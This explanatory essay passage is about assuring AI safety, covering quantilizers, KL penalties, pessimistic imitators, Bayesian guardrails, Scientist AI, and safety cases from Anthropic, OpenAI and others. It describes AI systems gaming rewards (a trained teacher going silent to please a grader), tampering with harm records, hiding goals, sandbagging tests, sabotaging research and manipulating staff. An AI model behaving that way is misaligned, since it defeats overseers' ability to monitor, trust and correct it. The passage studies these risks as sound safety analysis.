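To see why, let D(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions outside the best fraction get a probability of zero. Under the baseline, the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them add up to 1. For every action,

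Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, in any unit, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × baseline's expected harm

The proof works for any c(a), so the bound covers every kind of harm. Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing actions achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

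If the baseline causes a disaster once in a million actions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's disaster rate is at most one in 10,000 actions. Over 10,000 actions, the expected number of disasters is therefore at most one, compared with 0.01 for the baseline.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The factor of 1/q is exact, but someone still has to measure how often the baseline causes harm. By the rule of three, showing that it causes fewer than one disaster in a million actions requires about 3 million actions without one. Testing the quantilizer directly could establish its bound of 1 in 10,000 with only 30,000 disaster-free trials. The guarantee therefore doesn't reduce the evidence needed. Its advantage is that people may already have a long record of the baseline behaviour, and this record comes from real use instead of tests that a model might recognise.

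That record may not apply when many copies of a system act together. One copy selling a stock does little damage, but a million copies selling at once could crash the market.

The baseline's good effects can also hide its harms. Suppose half of its actions do unnoticed good worth 100 and half do unnoticed harm worth 100. The average is zero, so the baseline looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when unnoticed effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, and only their average is known, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee.

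Long tasks weaken the guarantee much more. If an agent writes a 20-line program and applies a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to each line, each line can become 10 times as likely as under the baseline, and the whole program 10^20 times as likely. The agent might routinely write a harmful program that a trusted programmer would practically never write, even though each line looks ordinary. The bound on total harm stays at 10 times the baseline's only if each line does its harm separately, but sabotage usually depends on how the parts combine.

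Developers can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once, to whole programs. The agent then produces programs no better than the best tenth of what the programmer would write. A smaller q allows better results but weakens the bound. If only one in a billion of the plans a team of scientists would produce cures a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10^−9 to choose that plan reliably. With a baseline disaster rate of one in a million, the upper bound on the chance of disaster is then 1,000, which is useless because probabilities never exceed 1. Keeping the bound at 1 in 100,000 with the same baseline requires a q of at least 0.1.

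Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them. Each system had to maximise a flawed score. For example, a simulated robot meant to hop forwards earned points for leaning forwards, and a maximiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks when judged by what the designer actually wanted, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

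### The penalty used in training language models

Developers already limit departures from a baseline when they train language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they keep a copy of the model as a reference model. To stop the new model from drifting too far from it in pursuit of reward, they subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all outputs a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a))

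Here π(a) is the new model's probability of producing output a, and β(a) is the reference model's. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two models behave identically. If the new model sometimes produces an output that the reference model never would, the divergence is infinite.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it might take 100 times as likely, so its divergence from the baseline is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But another system with the same divergence can be far more dangerous. Let ε be the chance of a disaster under the reference model and p the chance under the new one. Raising the chance from ε to p requires a divergence of at least

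p × ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

If ε is one in a million, a divergence of 4.6 nats allows p to reach 38%, whereas the quantilizer's bound was 1 in 10,000. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, so turning a very rare disaster into a common one adds little to it. Limiting it gives firm protection only against actions that the reference model never takes, or takes so rarely that even the logarithm is large.

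### What an imitator can't rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem with the reference. Nobody knows a trusted person's exact probabilities, so the reference is a model trained to imitate people, and it can't rule out everything they would never do. For example, a careful engineer might never delete the company's backups, while an imitator with limited data gives this a 1 in 10,000 chance. A new system that deletes them with the same probability has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineer.

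The main theorem shows how an agent can exploit that leftover probability. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how a person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves the same way until some new event, such as the first snowfall in July, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

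The second hypothesis takes slightly longer to write down. If it takes 20 more bits, the imitator assigns it about a millionth (2^−20) of the weight of the first. An agent can wait for the event and then pursue reward for the rest of its life, with a total penalty of about 14 nats. More data about the person barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in an ordinary language model, Mixtral. The original model played a student. They used reinforcement learning to train a modified version to play a teacher, rewarding it for making the student's replies sound positive. They set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation on the teacher's divergence from the original model.

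Allowed to diverge from the original model by 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the grader scored silence as neutral, which was enough to make silence worthwhile. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the original model also gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Ten nats is roughly enough for a teacher to always behave in a way that the original model does in 1 of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often. When another language model compared conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

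The experiment shows that a small divergence budget can allow a lasting change in behaviour. Developers who watch only the average divergence per word could miss this, because the same total divergence gives a lower average in a longer conversation. However, a silent teacher does no serious damage, and the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that the most rewarding behaviour is simple to describe.

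Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates. If one hypothesis gives an action 60% and another gives it 40%, the imitator uses 40%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. A system within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the person too, and it never does anything the person would never do.

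No one yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and building one would solve only part of the problem. If the person causes a disaster once in a million actions, a system within 4.6 nats of that person could still cause one 38% of the time.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

The same pessimism can apply to harm itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The committee's highest estimate of harm is a safe upper bound because it can't be lower than the correct member's estimate.

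The guardrail gives each theory a weight, based on its prior weight (before any data) and how well it predicts the data. Here is an invented example with four theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

A guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would allow this one if it used the weighted average, which is 3.6%. The cautious guardrail instead goes down the list and keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those above it. With α = 0.05 it keeps A, B and C, so the bound is 20% and it blocks the action. With α = 0.01 it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

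The theorem states how small α has to be. Let δ be the chance of error that the designers will accept. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays on the list and the bound always holds. The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. The observations don't have to be independent, so the theorem still applies when the system's actions affect what it sees next.

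Above all, the theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has some prior weight. It also assumes that the system calculates the weights exactly. A real system would have to estimate them with a neural network, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Even with exact weights, α may have to be extremely small. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, a true theory of 1,000 bits (about 125 letters of text) starts with a weight of about 10^−301. For 99% confidence, α must then be below about 10^−303, so a theory with almost no support could block an action.

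Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. When α was close to zero, there were few explosions, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average. There were at most 1,024 candidate theories, and the researchers could guarantee that the true one was among them only because they had built the machine.

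Keeping unlikely theories under consideration can help prevent an agent from tampering with the records of harm so that real harm goes unrecorded. Until the first tampering, the data can't distinguish the theory that "harm" means real harm from the theory that it means recorded harm. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the real-harm theory counts tampering as harm.

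### Why the worst case was easier in physics

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could assume the worst and still reach a reassuring answer, because the size of a nitrogen nucleus limited how bad the worst case could be. An AI system's actions have no comparable limit, because a theory can fit all the data and still put the probability of harm at 100%. For example, a theory could say that a button has been safe every time so far but will cause a catastrophe the next time someone presses it. Nobody can refute this before the button is pressed. A guardrail that accounts for such theories blocks every action, but designers who exclude them are judging them too unlikely to matter, without a physical law to support that judgement. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as their first open problem. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would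 make the guardrail depend on a baseline policy again.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail of this kind needs a predictor that estimates harm honestly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The design gives it no lasting goals and no way to act except by answering. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that it could in principle check any agent, however developers had built that agent. The long-term plan is to train it from scratch, which would differ greatly from how companies now build their leading models.

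A predictor that acquired hidden goals could understate the harm of actions it favoured. In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, released a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that training rewards the predictor for explaining data and never for what happens after people act on its answers. The predictor also learns to treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true.

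To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to give coordinated, misleading answers to many questions. Training does not favour this and penalises the inaccuracy. The argument also assumes that such coordination is rare among the predictors that training could start from. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Bengio similarly argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

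That assumption is the weakest part, because wrong answers can have a common cause, as when separate teams of programmers make the same mistake. If a harmful plan required wrong answers to 100 questions, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all of them wrong would be 10^−100. But a single rule, such as understating the harm of anything that keeps the predictor in use, could produce all 100 wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests that simple rules are the hardest for a learner to exclude, although it concerns an imitator, not a predictor trained in LawZero's way.

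LawZero describes the result as a formal case that depends on its assumptions, and has proposed experiments to test them. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, larger agents built around the predictor, or isolated honest mistakes. Such mistakes matter a great deal in a guardrail, because underestimating the harm of a single irreversible action could allow a catastrophe.

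## Combining arguments and deciding what is enough

A capability test, a guardrail and a proof about software each cover only some of the routes to an AI catastrophe, so developers combine them in a safety case. The combined argument can be far stronger than any of its parts, but it may be barely stronger than one of them if the parts can fail for the same reason.

### How a safety case fits together

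*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model can't carry out this kind of attack". Evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim. A top claim covers the whole system in a stated setting, and sub-claims cover the separate dangers.

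Suppose a company claims that offering a new model through its own website will not cause a catastrophe in the next six months. A much simplified case might have three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would void it if false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't help anyone develop a new biological weapon | Proxy tasks and trials with experts | Better prompts or tools won't greatly improve its performance |
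| Filters block help with known weapons | Months of attempts to get past the filters | Nobody steals the model |
| The model won't sabotage the company's own research | Behaviour in tests and monitoring of real use | The model can't hide its behaviour from testers and monitors |

If somebody steals the model, they can run it without the filters. The sub-claim about known weapons then fails, and so does the top claim. Writing down such assumptions in advance lets the company decide which discoveries should make it withdraw the model.

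The top claim depends on every sub-claim being true, so their chances of error add up, as they do over the steps of a single argument. Supporting a sub-claim with several arguments reduces the chance of error, because the sub-claim loses its support only if all of them are unsound.

### What a second argument adds

Ord and colleagues' formula adds the risk when an argument is sound to the risk when it isn't. Suppose a company argues from tests that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and catastrophe has a 1% chance if it is. Then

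P(X) = 0.99 × 10^−6 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10^−4

The risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what the company claimed, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Now suppose the company adds an argument from monitoring, which is just as reliable and fails independently of the tests. Both are unsound with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 10^−4. The contribution from unsound arguments becomes

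10^−4 × 0.01 = 10^−6

This is a hundredfold improvement. But if half of the flaws that could ruin the argument from tests would also ruin the one from monitoring, both fail together about 0.5% of the time, and the contribution is

0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10^−5

The extra argument has then only halved the risk. Adding a third argument, or even a tenth, with the same flaws would not reduce it much further. Even if the two arguments share only 1% of their flaws, the contribution to the risk is about twice what it would be if they were fully independent. Past a certain point, a company gains more by removing a shared flaw than by adding another argument with the same flaw.

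The figure of one half is invented. Estimating the real one would require comparing many AI safety cases with what later happened, and few cases exist so far. But there are good reasons to expect a lot of overlap, just as Butler and Finelli expected separately written programs to fail on the same difficult inputs.

One reason is that a company bases its tests, filters and monitors on the same threat models. If those threat models leave out a route to catastrophe, the tests won't cover it, the filters won't block it and the monitors won't flag it.

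The same developer also usually trains the model, runs most of the tests and writes the safety case. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that outsiders can't confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one they are using, or that the test transcripts are complete. If the systems differ or transcripts are missing, this could undermine several arguments at once.

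Many arguments also assume that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Anthropic based its February 2026 argument about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models and with training gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Alignment tests found no such goals.
3. The model isn't capable enough to undermine those tests.
4. It has limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down and to complete long tasks.

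If Opus 4.6 had been much more capable than it appeared, claims 3 and 4 would have been wrong. Claim 2 would have lost most of its support, because a model that can undermine a test can also pass it. Anthropic did consider whether deliberate underperformance could have distorted the results. But four claims that depend on each other this closely give much less protection than four independent ones.

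### What safety engineers object to

Engineers have written safety cases since 1965, beginning in the British nuclear industry. Some of them think AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI safety cases treat a finished model as safe because its developer looked for problems and didn't find any. They argue that airliners are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case for an AI model should likewise start before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

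They illustrate this with knowledge about weapons. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are imperfect, so it trains the model further and writes down the remaining risk. A "risk owner" then has to accept that risk or pay to reduce it.

Records like these would improve AI safety cases, but the comparison with aircraft has a limit. An engineer can calculate how a thicker beam changes the load a wing can bear, whereas AI developers mostly discover a model's abilities after training it. They can't tell what the model can do from even a complete record of careful decisions.

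Assurance normally begins by drawing a boundary between the system and its surroundings and listing the system's operating conditions. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that applying this method to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. If the boundary is too narrow, the safety case misses risks that the developer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. An agent that writes software and starts other agents can keep changing what belongs inside the boundary. Long also notes that safety engineers usually concentrate on intended use, whereas several of the main threats from AI involve deliberate misuse.

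A well-organised case may also hide the fact that nobody understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as companies work faster and use AI to write their documents. They consider a good safety case necessary but not sufficient evidence of understanding. Its writers may have made it coherent by leaving out awkward facts, or by drawing the boundary so narrowly that it excludes the difficulties.

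Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. They imagined a robotics company that wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The case covered only use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. They read its threshold for severe harm as more than $1 billion, while the imaginary company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. After a team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial, the company's decision changed from whether to deploy the model to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence.

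During the trial, the team compared its new case with guidance on human insiders, such as employees who steal secrets, and found that the case had ignored the possibility that an AI system might manipulate staff into doing harm. The team might have tested its controls for months without noticing, because the threat was not on its list. Checking a case against another field's experience is therefore a sensible way to look for common flaws. However, the trial was a role-play, and the team didn't test whether its methods could be used to tell if a real decision-maker understands a case.

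### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases for training an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

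*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run's safety case. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could void the case, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

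These rules meet part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism because they apply during training. The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to write. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases, which Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. Risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, whereas OpenAI's dissent report has a more modest purpose. An employee paid to look for flaws will probably find some, but that employee works for the same company and may well use the same threat models.

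In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that any procedure can make safety cases reliable enough to control AI development. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Approving each release separately would also miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research. Westover prefers restrictions that need no safety case, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

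### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safeguards to the dangers of its models. Under earlier versions, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had crossed a yes-or-no capability threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that version 3, adopted in February 2026, relies less on thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Regular risk reports now cover all of the company's models together with its safeguards. When a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic must discuss how it affects the previous report.

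The February report rated the risk from each of four threats as low or very low. It concluded that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety measures practical and informing the public about AI.

The report also distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's models add to the danger from other companies' models, and absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and safeguards. If five companies offer models that give the same help with making a weapon, withdrawing one would hardly reduce the danger, so each company's marginal risk is small even if the absolute risk is large. Anthropic assesses both, so it does not rely on the smaller figure alone.

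Judging risk as a whole makes sense because two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and a capability threshold doesn't account for safeguards. Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for help with known weapons, but Anthropic judged that filters, access controls and security kept the risk "very low but not negligible". A weaker model that anyone could download without filters might be more dangerous. Many of Anthropic's tests were also saturated, so a firm yes or no would have overstated the certainty.

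The argument against the change is that "low" is much harder to refute than "the model can't do this", because a single successful test disproves a claim of inability but no test result directly contradicts an overall judgement. Anthropic had found no staff who thought Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automated research. Of the 18 people it asked about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic's index of general ability was also rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the change in trend.

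Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research. It pointed out that the index reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, and that early claims of large contributions from AI had not held up when investigated. These arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic may well have been right that the model was below the threshold. But a company that had to rule out the capability would have needed grounds to dismiss every one of those survey answers, while a company making an overall judgement can weigh them against other evidence.

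Anthropic still uses thresholds, so it has not entirely abandoned ruling out risks. Its larger concession is in how it treats uncertainty. Under a strict rule-out, doubt about a model leads to stronger safeguards. In a cost-benefit test, the company estimates both the risk and the benefits itself, and it can accept an uncertain risk if it expects large enough benefits.

### A number, a comparison or a consensus

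Nuclear regulators put a number on the risk they will accept, as Compton supposedly did for atmospheric ignition. Under the 2014 edition of the *Safety Assessment Principles*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, new plants should have a risk below 1 in 100,000 a year of an accident at the site that would kill 100 people or more. The long-term objective is 1 in 10 million a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

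Under this standard, the operator bears the burden of proof. If catastrophe has a 1% chance when all of an AI developer's arguments are unsound, the probability that they are all unsound would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to meet the British objective. For the two arguments that share half their flaws, that probability is 500 times too high.

Even in the nuclear industry, calculated risks can be too low. At least five power reactors have suffered a core meltdown in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those reactor-years came from old designs or from countries with different rules, so the figure doesn't show that any particular calculation was wrong. But three of the five were at Fukushima in 2011, where a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators meant to protect the plant if it lost its main power supply.

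British operators must also make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI. They note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, which would make even a negligible chance of one an infinite risk, and they think the principle eases this problem. The principle doesn't ease it by itself, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would still have to choose a probability low enough to accept.

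A developer can avoid choosing a threshold for acceptable risk by comparing a system's risk with one that people already accept. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes, AI systems often replace people or software that nobody formally certified, so developers argue that the new system is no worse. This works for driverless cars because researchers can count human drivers' crashes per mile, but nobody has a similar count for deliberate pandemics.

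Comparisons can also allow risk to creep upwards. If each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk that people accepted last time, the risk could be about 2.6 times as high after ten models. The developer only has to show that its system is close enough to the baseline, so people who think the baseline is already too dangerous have to prove it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much stricter standard. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it.

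This standard doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability, but someone still has to decide how much dissent a consensus can include. Experts can also be wrong as a group. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about three decades too late. Agreement is therefore most convincing when scientists can point to evidence that supports it, as physicists could with the energy balance.

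OpenAI has proposed a middle course between its current practice and a prohibition. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company's leaders want AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. Developers would have to meet that requirement at every step, but they could start before scientists agreed that the whole path was safe.

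### The cost of waiting

A strict standard of proof can also do harm. OpenAI says that AI is helping to find treatments for diseases, and patients who need those treatments would be worse off if progress stopped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. He adds that this must not "become an excuse for recklessness". Westover, who wants development slowed now, accepts that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

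Whether waiting is safer depends on how much the extra safety work reduces the risk. Suppose that releasing a model now has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a year of safety work would cut this to 1% but add a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe caused by a less careful rival. The total risk of waiting is then about 1.5%, so waiting is safer. If the year of work cuts the model's own risk only to 1.8%, the total is about 2.3%, and waiting is more dangerous.

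People who accept the same arithmetic still disagree because nobody can measure these probabilities. Westover thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it is several months ahead of China and much Chinese progress comes from following American work, so an American slowdown would also slow China. That argument is weaker if China can keep up its pace without American work to follow.

The need for defences also varies with how a model is used. A company could reasonably accept some risk to let trusted security teams use a powerful model to find and repair software flaws. Letting the same model run AI research with little supervision would need a separate justification and much stronger evidence that it was safe.
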